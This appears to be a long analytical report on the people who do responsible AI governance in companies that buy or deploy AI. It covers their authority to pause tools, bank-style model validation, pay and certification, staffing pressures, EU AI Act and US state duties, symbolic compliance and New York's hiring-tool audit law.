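Even chief AI officers often lack independent power, according to several November 2026 news reports on a survey by IBM (2026). Between April and June 2026, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 chief AI officers and other senior executives responsible for AI, across 20 industries and 33 countries or territories. Only 18% had full control over decisions about AI investment. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 15% had full authority over AI workforce strategy.

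The 18% figure is less striking than headlines have made it seem. Large investments normally need the agreement of a finance chief or a board, so few executives of any kind have full control over them. The figure also measures control over spending, which is different from the power to change or stop a project. An executive who cannot approve a $5 million purchase alone may still be able to block a hiring tool. Even an executive who controls the whole budget may not want to block it.

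A more relevant result is that 75% of those surveyed said governance, risk or compliance delays "AI-driven action". If that includes delays to projects, somebody at most of these companies has some power to slow AI down, and the chief AI officer is often the one complaining about it. But the phrase could equally refer to an AI agent waiting for a person's approval, or to a form waiting in someone's inbox. Delays also protect people only if reviewers use the time to find and fix problems.

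Decision rights were also often unclear. While 73% had defined where human oversight was non-negotiable, only 61% said that the right to make decisions about AI was clearly defined and consistently applied. Similarly, in a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, 37% found ownership of AI-related leadership decisions inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*). When decision rights are unclear, a reviewer cannot be sure who has the authority to overrule her.

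IBM also identified a "high-impact" group of AI leaders whose organisations reported better results. They were nearly four times as likely as the rest to say they could quickly pause or redirect an AI system without disrupting operations. Of this group, 96% stopped or cut spending on projects that failed to deliver, even those with a senior sponsor, compared with 46% of the others. The survey cannot show that these habits caused the better results, and IBM sells AI and advice on using it. The spending figures also concern projects that failed to deliver, not ones that delivered by treating people unfairly.

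A governance lead's authority to pause a tool is much easier to use if the company keeps a workable manual process. Suppose the retailer discovers in December that the hiring tool ranks older applicants too low. The governance lead may have the authority to switch it off, but if shop managers no longer have time to read applications themselves, doing so would leave shops short of staff before Christmas.

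### Model validation in banks

Banks have a longer tradition of letting employees block a model. They use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they could lose, and a serious mistake can cost them a great deal. In 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that called for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical analysis by people who understood the model, were independent enough to judge it objectively, and could get it changed.

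Under that guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have some independence from the people who built or used a model, enough knowledge to find its weaknesses, and support from managers senior enough to act on their findings. These conditions are relevant to several problems in the interview studies. The scientist with three months before launch had the competence but very little influence, and an employee whose bonus depends on the launch would have the wrong incentives.

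A bank might apply this to a new model for personal loans. The developers enter the model in the bank's register and hand over its documents, data and test results. A validator outside their team checks whether the reasoning behind the model makes sense. She reruns some of the tests, compares the model with a simpler one, and tries unusual inputs. She also compares past predictions with what borrowers did.

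Suppose she finds that 7% of self-employed borrowers defaulted, when the model had predicted 4%. Under a typical bank policy, she could approve the model for salaried applicants only, demand a correction by a certain date, or withhold approval. Without her approval, the model cannot go into normal use. The developers could appeal to a committee or to the chief risk officer, who might allow a temporary exception with limits on lending. These more senior people can overrule her, but they have to do so openly.

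The 2011 guidance also covered models that banks buy. A vendor may keep its formula secret, but the bank can still ask for test evidence, try the model on its own customers and compare its predictions with actual results. The retailer's trial of the hiring tool used much the same approach. Bank examiners can ask to see the validation records, but no comparable official routinely visits a clothing retailer.

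The 2011 guidance to banks did not have the force of law. It also predates today's language models, so a bank should check what its supervisors currently expect before relying on it.

Validation is a promising design, but there is little evidence on how it works for responsible AI. Hadley and colleagues' study of algorithm review boards covered finance, and Wang and colleagues interviewed three finance employees, who talked about customers, training and the slower pace of their industry. Neither study reports how many models validators rejected or how often a senior manager overruled them.

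Deng and colleagues summarise a few studies in which companies in finance, human resources and health care formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the right skills. A validator who has never learned to test for discrimination may approve a discriminatory model in good faith, even with the authority to reject it.

Validation is also limited by its purpose, which is mainly to protect the bank from wrong or misused models. A loan model could predict defaults accurately and still reject one group far more often than another, and a validator who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. A bank that wants validators to protect customers too must include that in their instructions, or require separate approval from staff who check for discrimination.

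### Persuasion or a veto

Some practitioners think they achieve more by helping than by blocking. The interviewee at the manufacturer in Wang and colleagues' study said, "We try not to be a gate", and preferred the image of a steering wheel. The argument is that managers who expect help rather than a refusal will bring a rough idea to the governance lead while it is still easy to change, instead of completing the purchase first or hiding it.

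The interviews partly support this. Another participant in the same study had seen resistant colleagues soften after working with a reliable, pleasant reviewer. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study of technology companies, interviewees also said that informal talks and workshops led to productive projects. But the product teams that cooperated at these companies often had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. Persuasion may therefore work best on the teams that need it least and fail to reach teams with risky products and tight deadlines.

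Early consultation can also be impractical. One finance interviewee in Wang and colleagues' study described thousands of teams working on thousands of models, 80% of which never go into use. Reviewing all of them from the start would waste most of the reviewers' time. At a company like that, a gate, such as a checkpoint before a model goes live, makes more sense.

Supporters of a veto point to launch dates, since a reviewer with good arguments and friendly colleagues can still lose when the company has already announced the product. Ahlawat and colleagues provide fairly good evidence of this, because people at several companies described schedules taking priority over fixes. Companies that buy AI also have deadlines, as the retailer did when its vendor's discount was about to expire.

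Evidence that a veto would do better is much weaker. The best-known call for one comes from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, separately from their interviews. Thirteen groups of four to six people discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups recommended that employees, oversight committees, investors and board members all be able to stop a system, and that no other consideration overrule a decision to stop. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and nobody tested the idea. Hadley and colleagues also did not measure whether the review boards that could stop a project prevented more harm than those that could not.

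An absolute veto would also have drawbacks. If a reviewer refused a tool that helps a hospital spot sepsis, the hospital might avoid a complaint about bias, but some patients would get treatment later. If the hospital blames her only for approving bad tools, she has little reason to consider those patients. Managers may also try to avoid her. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, some product teams made ethics decisions without consulting the ethics team, in part because they resented its attempts to tell them what was right. The ethics team sometimes had to redo the work.

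The possibility of a refusal makes persuasion easier. Ethics staff at companies with formal release procedures had more bargaining power, even though product teams still owned the products. A bank's validator may seldom need to reject a model if developers know that she can. Her power would then be hard to judge from her rejection rate, since a low rate could mean either that developers take her seriously or that she approves everything.

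A limited veto seems most sensible on this evidence. At the retailer, the governance lead could pause any high-risk purchase. Only a named executive outside the department that wants the purchase could lift the pause, and would have to give reasons in writing. The head of recruitment could argue for her tool but not approve it. An urgent and useful purchase could still go ahead, and someone would be accountable for it.

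The company should also count how often the executive lifts a pause. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a similar check for technology firms, which could record how often they approve product updates that breach a fairness threshold. If the retailer's executive lifts 19 pauses out of 20 without asking for changes, the governance lead can only advise in practice, even though the policy document grants a veto.

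## Pay, promotion and job security

A practitioner who delays a purchase can lose the goodwill of the manager who wanted it, and may struggle to show what the company gained. At the retailer's yearly appraisals, for example, the head of recruitment might report that shops now fill vacancies nine days sooner, while the governance lead might report that she delayed the hiring tool for five weeks and got the vendor to remove a time limit. Nobody can identify the applicants who would have missed out on a job because of the limit, since they never faced it.

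She can measure some of her work. If recruiters find 14 good candidates among the 200 low-scoring applications, she can report that the tool scored 7% of that group too low. But once the vendor improves the tool, recruiters will find fewer such candidates, and a manager who judges her by the number of problems she finds would rate her lower even though her work had succeeded. In the IAPP's spring 2024 survey, 61% of respondents said that a lack of tangible metrics made it harder to report on AI governance, more than chose any other obstacle.

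### Careers in ethics at technology firms

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest account of how this affects people's careers. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at technology and consulting firms with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded.

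Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff, but they had launch dates to meet. They often asked for advice only after training the model, so an ethics employee who did a thorough job became the reason a product was late. Interviewees had much better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, but few companies required this.

Companies also rewarded results that ethics work rarely produced, such as revenue and monthly users. One interviewee had interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before.

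Frequent reorganisations made things worse, because ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on people they knew. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Each new boss would have known little about his earlier work, and so had little basis for appraising him. Few people outside the ethics teams may have known about their work. When the researchers separately asked ten product managers at large technology firms, six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

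This left individuals to decide whether to speak up, and to bear the consequences. One interviewee called arguing loudly for a slower launch "a risky thing to do". Another, whom the researchers call Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that if a serious fault appeared near a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to blow the whistle, with "no protections in place for me". Interviewees said people from marginalised groups often felt this pressure most, partly because their experience of discrimination made it harder to stay quiet. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

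The study is good evidence that people in these jobs felt vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about promotion, because the researchers did not compare anyone's appraisals or pay with their colleagues'. They inferred the harm to careers from how companies set goals. That inference is reasonable, but the problem may not be specific to responsible AI, since a security engineer who delays a launch might have the same complaint.

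### Which of these pressures reach ordinary companies

The problem with metrics probably carries over best to companies that do not make AI, since it is not specific to software. Hospitals measure waiting times and insurers count settled claims, but neither has an obvious way to count the patients or customers whom a review protected. Pressure to launch should be weaker at companies that buy AI, though their managers still have deadlines.

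Constant reorganisation is partly a habit of software firms, which rearrange teams as quickly as they change products. A bank's legal department is probably more stable. But an ordinary company may have only one or two people doing responsible AI work and a single executive who supports them, so one departure can have much the same effect as a reorganisation. At Randstad, the AI governance programme moved away from IT after the chief technology officer left.

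The risk of speaking up depends a lot on the job. A bank employs model validators to find fault, so a validator who objects is doing what her manager expects. The retailer's governance lead can't rely on that expectation, though she is also a privacy lawyer and could lose her AI duties without losing her job. A formal procedure would help her. If every high-risk purchase needs an impact assessment, the head of recruitment has less reason to take it personally when she asks for one. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under such procedures and usually liked them.

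### Documentation as a performance target

One way to reward the work is to include it in employees' targets. According to Deng and colleagues, several recent studies found that some practitioners' key performance indicators, the measures a company uses to appraise its staff, now include good documentation of model tests. This would be a change from earlier years, when people mostly wrote such documents on their own initiative.

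The review offers thin evidence for a trend towards documentation targets in appraisals. It cites two studies. *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) is about how people learn, and its findings do not mention documentation targets. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) is about involving domain experts in correcting unrepresentative training data, so it is an unlikely source for a claim about appraisals. Some companies may well set such targets, but I would not call it a trend based on these studies.

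A documentation target could also reward the wrong thing. One trainer whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed distinguished between checking that a team had followed a process and checking the results, such as the number of fixes. If the retailer's governance lead has a target of 40 completed assessments a year, she can reach it fastest by approving easy requests and copying old answers. Her manager might appraise her work better by reviewing three or four difficult cases in detail, asking what she found, what changed as a result, and whether the change was still in place six months later.

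### Pay

People who work on AI governance are fairly well paid, at least those who answer salary surveys. The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) is based on a March and April 2025 survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries.

| Group | Median salary |
| --- | --- |
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Both privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |
| Legal and compliance roles in the technology sector | $205,000 |
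| Technical AI governance roles in the technology sector | $221,000 |

The two technology groups had the highest median pay in the survey, so a bank or retailer probably pays less for similar work. Almost seven in ten respondents received a bonus.

The table's salary gap of more than a third is between different groups of people, so it does not show how much a privacy lawyer's pay would rise if she took on AI. Seniority probably explains part of the gap. Chief privacy officers earned $280,000 on average, and in the IAPP's 2024 privacy survey 69% of them had taken on AI governance. An infographic for the *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* gives a smaller difference of 16% between people who had taken on additional digital governance duties and those who had not. The lawyer could fairly quote that figure when asking for a raise, though it does not show that employers raised pay when they added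 the duties.

In contrast to the IAPP's result, a 2025 study of the data privacy job market found that advertised salaries were significantly lower for AI governance than for privacy, according to the trade publication HRTech Edge. One explanation is that the IAPP's respondents include many experienced people who moved into AI governance, while companies advertise more junior posts. All Tech Is Human's *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs* describes some advertised roles as junior positions with impressive titles that pay $85,000 to $120,000 for writing guidelines engineers can easily ignore. The piece is opinion, but it matches what practitioners say about their lack of power.

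### What a certificate is worth

According to the IAPP's infographic, people with its AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) earn 26% more than people with no certifications. The IAPP sells this certificate and promises on its *Certification* page to "increase your earning potential". However, the salary report states that its results are not necessarily meant to prove cause and effect.

The 26% could have other explanations. Experienced people may be more likely to take the exam, and well-funded employers may be more likely to pay for it. Location could matter even more, because the infographic gives base salaries of $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of certificate holders worked in North America and 30% in Europe, compared with 25% and 75% of people without certifications. If everyone earned the figure for their region, the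 holders would earn 27% more on average even if the certificate added nothing.

The comparison group is also small. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certification, so at most about 370 people, spread over many countries, did not. Following the same people before and after they earned the certificate would be more informative, especially if they were compared with similar colleagues who never earned it.

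A certificate may still help someone get an interview. Heather Domin, who heads responsible AI at the IT services company HCLTech and holds the AIGP herself, says in the IAPP's own 2025 report that the certificate stands out in recruiting. For a compliance officer with no AI experience, it is at least a quick way to show interest and some basic knowledge.

### More duties for smaller teams

In companies that do not make AI, responsible AI work mostly goes to people who already have another job. Kanthasamy and colleagues found that 68% of the privacy professionals who gained new responsibilities in 2024 took on AI governance. Many took on other duties too. Among chief privacy officers, 69% had taken on data governance and ethics, and 37% had taken on compliance with cybersecurity rules.

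Privacy teams and budgets appear to be shrinking, which would make the extra work harder to absorb. Kanthasamy and colleagues described both as growing, but ISACA (2026) more recently reported that the median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026, and that half of respondents expected a smaller privacy budget within a year. If each of those five people spends one day a week on AI, the team has the equivalent of four people left for privacy work, compared with eight in 2025.

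The fall in the median from eight to five may overstate the cuts, because the median would drop even without job losses if more people from small companies answered in 2026. ISACA's members also work more in audit and security than the IAPP's. But respondents' answers suggest strain, as 47% said their technical privacy roles were understaffed and 65% found their job more stressful than five years earlier. They most often blamed the rapid evolution of technology, which 71% found stressful, up from 63% the year before.

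### Learning the work without a teacher

Staff who are given AI duties this way also have to learn the subject on the job. Madaio and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 people who had developed training on responsible AI. Of the 40 interviewees, 35 were in the United States. All seven researchers had worked at a large technology company.

Most of the interviewees had learned on the job, largely on their own. They searched company files, read research papers and books, took online courses, and followed people on social media. Many worried about whether the material was reliable. Finding it could also depend on knowing the right term, since one company had used "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI" at different times for much the same subject. A hospital compliance officer would find this even harder, with fewer colleagues to ask and probably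 no internal library.

Formal training did not fill the gap. Trainers knew that people learned best by discussing cases in small groups, but their companies wanted short courses that many employees could take alone. Much of the material taught people to calculate fairness metrics or follow company procedures. At one company, employees knew that AI principles existed but could not name any of them. Learners also wanted to know how to raise a concern with a manager. That might have been the most useful lesson for someone in Dave's position, but trainers found it hard to teach.

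Colleagues filled part of the gap by starting reading groups and answering questions, often as a side project. *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio, 2025) studied this kind of learning in workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. An ordinary company could support it cheaply by giving its governance lead a few paid hours a month to meet people doing the same job elsewhere. If she has to do this in her own time, she is likely to stop when she gets busy with other work.

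### Burnout and layoffs

Deng and colleagues report that understaffing is a major cause of burnout in responsible AI, because practitioners keep going beyond their formal roles to get the work done. Some of their colleagues avoid the field and choose work with better resources. HRTech Edge reports that, for the second year running, burnout was the main reason privacy professionals entered the job market, ahead of pay. In the IAPP's salary survey, 71% said they would move for a pay raise. The two findings are compatible, since someone may start looking because of exhaustion and then take the offer that pays most.

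The evidence on layoffs is mostly anecdotal. Some of the trainers in Madaio and colleagues' study had seen their teams absorbed into others, and some companies had laid trainers off. Deng and colleagues describe policy and design roles in responsible AI as fragile, but two of the three studies they cite are by Ali and colleagues and by Rakova and colleagues, so their paper adds little independent support. None of these studies compares layoffs among responsible AI staff with layoffs in other departments.

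A company that has added responsible AI work to existing jobs can cut that work without dismissing anyone. The retailer could tell its governance lead to spend both her AI days on data protection again. She would keep her salary and the change would not appear in layoff figures, but the hiring tool would no longer have a reviewer. Newcomers may have less job security than she does. According to HRTech Edge, contract-to-hire arrangements, in which people start on a temporary contract, overtook direct hiring in data privacy for the first time in 2025.

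### Routes in and out

People usually move into the role from a related one. The IAPP's case studies suggest that new AI governance programmes often hire a manager from privacy or data management. Many privacy staff came from other fields themselves. In ISACA's survey, 55% of respondents said at least half of their privacy staff had started in a completely different career, and 48% said their teams were training people from elsewhere in the company. Some of the people Madaio and colleagues interviewed had previously worked on medical ethics, or on data privacy in city government. At TELUS, any employee can join the purple-team tests of AI systems, so people can try some of the work before changing jobs.

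Where practitioners go next is harder to trace. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues went from a large technology company to a nonprofit, and two interviewed by Madaio and colleagues had moved from industry to universities. Others probably go into consulting, since professional services firms seem to do much of the hiring in AI governance. People who came from law or compliance can also return to those fields with useful experience.

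Neither the salary survey nor the interview studies track moves between ordinary companies and AI laboratories, so any account of them is partly a guess. A bank's privacy lawyer could plausibly join a laboratory's legal or policy team, where her knowledge of data protection would be useful. She would find it much harder to move into alignment research without technical research experience. A laboratory employee who moved to a bank would bring a knowledge of models that many companies lack, but would probably have to accept lower pay.

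## How laws shape the work

Privacy lawyers and compliance officers do much of the responsible AI work in ordinary companies, and most of their other tasks exist because a law requires them. They may come to do only the AI work that the law requires, too. That would still protect job applicants if a law made companies test their hiring tools and fix the problems they found. It is a problem when a company completes every required form but the forms don't change how the tool works.

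The best sign that a law has made a difference is a deployment that a company changed or cancelled because of it. In a small example, Foodstuffs North Island raised its match threshold after a recommendation by the privacy commissioner. The job is wider than compliance if reviewers also consider harms that no law names. A reviewer might object, for instance, to scheduling software that tells part-time staff their shifts only a day ahead, even where that is legal. If a company can show only completed paperwork, its reviews may have achieved nothing, or they may have led to changes early in a project that the final form doesn't record.

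### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The Act's main duties for deployers concern high-risk uses, which include sorting CVs and scoring borrowers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for technical standards on how to comply. They had published one of these standards by October 2026.

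*Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, lists what deployers will have to do. They must follow the provider's instructions, check the data they put in, monitor the system, and suspend it and inform others if it creates a risk. They must also assign competent people to oversee it and give them the authority and support to do so. If the retailer in the earlier example hires in the EU, shop managers who read only the top ten names would hardly meet that standard. The governance lead would have to name someone with the time and power to overrule the ranking.

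She would also have to make sure that the retailer keeps the tool's logs for at least six months and tells applicants that it uses the tool. If the retailer used a similar tool for promotions, the European Commission's *Article 26* would require it to inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

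Some deployers must also assess how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score borrowers or price life and health insurance, so it applies to a bank's credit model but not to a clothing retailer's hiring tool. The deployer must send the results to the authority that supervises the market. Since the July amendment, a company may copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into this one. That saves work, but a privacy lawyer who copies too much could describe how the bank stores income data without examining which applicants the model rejects.

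The amendment also lets deployers use data on ethnicity or disability to find and correct bias, though it does not require them to look for bias. They may use such data only if no other data would do, must delete it afterwards, and may not pass it to anyone else. The retailer could therefore measure a gap between ethnic groups but could not send the vendor the records behind it.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Emotion recognition at work has been banned since February 2025, so a reviewer has to check whether call-centre or interview software includes it. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendment removed the stricter duty to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and covers new transparency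 rules. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) notes that banks must now tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Legally, this duty falls on the chatbot's provider, but a bank that has its own chatbot built may count as the provider.

### American state and city rules

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so a retailer with shops in several states faces a different set of tasks in each.

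| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main tasks for a deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Get a yearly outside bias audit of hiring and promotion tools, publish a summary and notify candidates |
| California, employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | Keep records of automated decisions for four years |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act | Amended from January 2026 | Tell applicants and employees about AI in employment decisions, and check for discriminatory effects |
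| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Make sure no system has a discriminatory purpose |
| California, privacy regulations | Existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 | Give notice of automated decisions, explain them on request and, in many cases, let people opt out |
| Colorado, automated decision law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Give notice, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review |

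California's privacy regulations apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other information, and have the authority to change the decision. The governance lead would need to find out how shop managers use the ranking, because a policy's mention of "human review" would not show whether they meet these conditions.

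Under California's employment regulations, evidence of testing for bias can also help an employer that faces a discrimination claim. How much it helps depends on the quality of the testing, how recent it is and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found a gap between groups and ignored it might be worse off than if it had never tested. Practitioners therefore have good reason to insist on a budget for repairs before testing begins.

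Such duties can disappear quickly, as they did in Colorado. The state's 2024 law would have required deployers to run a risk management programme and carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that has neither requirement.

### How procedures come to stand for compliance

Symbolic compliance means adopting the offices, forms and procedures a law seems to require without changing what the organisation does. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman draws on decades of research on American employers to explain how it develops. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers, guided by personnel managers and lawyers, set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint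 procedures. Once most large employers had these, lawyers cited them in court. Judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether these measures worked, so the employers the law was supposed to control ended up deciding what it meant.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges became more likely over time to defer to such procedures. Under two 1998 Supreme Court rulings, an employer can sometimes defeat a claim of supervisor harassment by showing that it had a reasonable complaint procedure and the employee failed to use it. That may be unfair to an employee who stayed silent because she had seen colleagues treated badly after they complained.

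Procedures of this kind sometimes change outcomes. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) covers 708 private workplaces in the United States from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and appraisals did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Making particular people or committees responsible for increasing it did much more. Employers that appoint someone may already have been more committed, but the finding fits the problems that responsible AI practitioners describe when no one is responsible for a decision.

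Ari Waldman, a law professor, found the same pattern in privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes companies meeting broad duties with privacy officers, impact assessments, training and audits, some bought ready-made from vendors. Regulators then accepted these as signs of compliance. Facebook, for example, was under a Federal Trade Commission order that required regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although during that time the company had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on its users.

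An AI impact assessment could follow the same course, in which a law requires "appropriate" measures, the company adopts a template and a committee, and a court eventually accepts the completed template as proof of care. Texas has partly written this last step into law. A company there has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is better than a defence based on paperwork alone, because the company must have found the problem.

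Deng and colleagues think symbolic compliance may already be emerging in responsible AI. In the studies they reviewed, practitioners report documents that nobody uses and fear that reviews are becoming a box-ticking exercise. This suggests that some procedures are symbolic, but there is no evidence yet of how courts will treat them, because the EU's high-risk duties have not begun to apply. Lack of time and staff could also lead to box-ticking, even without legal pressure.

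### Legal pressure that built expertise

The main opposing account also concerns privacy. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the most influential officers in the United States and Germany, although they had expected detailed European laws to produce stronger practices than the patchy American ones. The officers in those two countries were senior, took part in business strategy, and had trained colleagues throughout the company to consider privacy early. In France and Spain, the work more often consisted of registering databases and filing documents.

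Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the American result partly to vague law. The Federal Trade Commission enforced a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so companies could not be sure of complying by completing a fixed list of tasks. They needed people who could judge what customers would object to and what the regulator might do next. Laws that made companies disclose data breaches added to the pressure, as did journalists and campaigners. In Germany, companies had to appoint data protection officers, who had allies in the works councils that represent employees.

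Edelman and these authors agree that vague laws leave companies to work out what compliance means. They disagree about what companies do next, which depends largely on who checks the result. A judge who sees a complaint procedure in a single case years later is easier to satisfy than a regulator that keeps bringing new cases.

The choice of interviewees also explains some of the disagreement. The first American privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed were regarded as leaders in their field, and they were describing their own achievements. Waldman later interviewed engineers and other technologists for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found that the officers' commitments had often not reached them, so a company with an excellent privacy officer can still design its products much as before.

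### New York's hiring law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI laws that have been in force long enough to study. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not require the tool to pass the audit, so the retailer could keep using its tool, which had a selection ratio of 0.70, as long as it published that figure on its website.

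In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers may still have been following the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

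The retailer's head of recruitment wrote that the tool "supports" shop managers. If a lawyer accepted that description, the company could conclude that it needed no audit. It would have a strong reason to reach that conclusion, because publishing a ratio of 0.70 could invite a discrimination lawsuit. That may be why nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. A more hopeful explanation is that some employers saw poor results and dropped or repaired their tools, which would show that the law was working. The students could not observe such decisions.

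The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city had done little to check whether companies were complying. The city department responsible for enforcement received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025, and 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not reach it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for each later violation, so a company might reasonably have decided that auditing its hiring tools would cost more than risking a fine.

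These results fit Bamberger and Mulligan's view that an active regulator matters. They fit Edelman's account less well, since most employers did not adopt even a visible procedure. But New York's law is unusual because it specifies the audit in great detail but defines loosely who needs one, so it may be a poor guide to the EU's rules. A practitioner in New York could still put the law to good use by recording why each tool is or is not covered and asking a shop manager to confirm the description is true.

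### Why some companies go further

Some companies pay attention to harms that the law does not cover. For *Business Data Ethics*, Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2023) interviewed and surveyed data ethics managers at leading companies about their reasons for doing so. The managers wanted to protect the company's reputation and keep customers' trust. They also hoped to prepare for or influence future regulation, attract and keep good employees, and act on the company's values. Many thought that existing law had fallen behind what advanced analytics could do, so a lawful use of data might still harm people or anger customers.

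This is the best evidence that the role can be more than compliance, but it comes from managers at companies known for taking responsible AI seriously. Several of their reasons also depend on people outside the company noticing what it does. A bank concerned about its reputation has reason to worry about a lending model that journalists might investigate, but much less reason to worry about how it chooses which debts to collect first. Preparing for future regulation is itself partly compliance, and that motive could weaken if lawmakers lose interest.

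### Compliance as employees describe it

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable view of companies. The researchers interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the United Kingdom, whom they recruited through their professional networks. Nine worked for software or social media companies, and the most common jobs were in IT security and data analysis. The interviewees thought that companies tended to do the legal minimum and often treated fines as an acceptable cost. Some said that making a company stop the offending activity would work better than fining it.

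Interviewees also said that when certification became a company goal, bonuses could depend on it, which gave employees a reason to assess systems generously. Assessors paid more attention to whether documents existed than to their quality. Companies could sometimes discuss an outside auditor's findings before the official report. The most serious claims have a narrow basis, as only two of the 15 interviewees, both in IT security, mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve.

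Ten interviewees described what amounted to blind faith in other companies' compliance, a problem more relevant to ordinary companies. They could not tell whether a supplier's controls were real, even by visiting it. A retailer is in the same position if it files a vendor's certificate with its impact assessment without trying the tool.

One senior data analyst said that analysts at finance and insurance companies present senior managers with models that have different trade-offs between profit and bias, and that the managers choose mainly according to their financial targets. If a company documented these meetings perfectly, the records would show that the managers had considered fairness but given more weight to financial targets.

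### When staff can see the point of a rule

Some of this resistance depends on how employees first learn about a rule. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tried presenting the AI Act to the people who build a product and letting them decide how to comply. They did this at a start-up that makes AI for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related jobs. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. The company's products were not high-risk, so it was preparing for the Act voluntarily.

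Jarvers extracted 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes on them, the most time the company's management would allow. They compared the requirements with their current work, proposed ways to meet them, and placed each on a chart of effort against impact.

Employees reacted well to rules that helped them or their users. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the engineers already wanted better records because customers' descriptions of faults were often incomplete. They set up one monitoring system for both purposes. The product already told users that they were dealing with AI, as the Act requires, so the team only had to check this and record it in writing. But the team rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as a lot of work for little impact. They thought these mainly served auditors,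 and described the benefits of documentation beyond compliance as "negligible".

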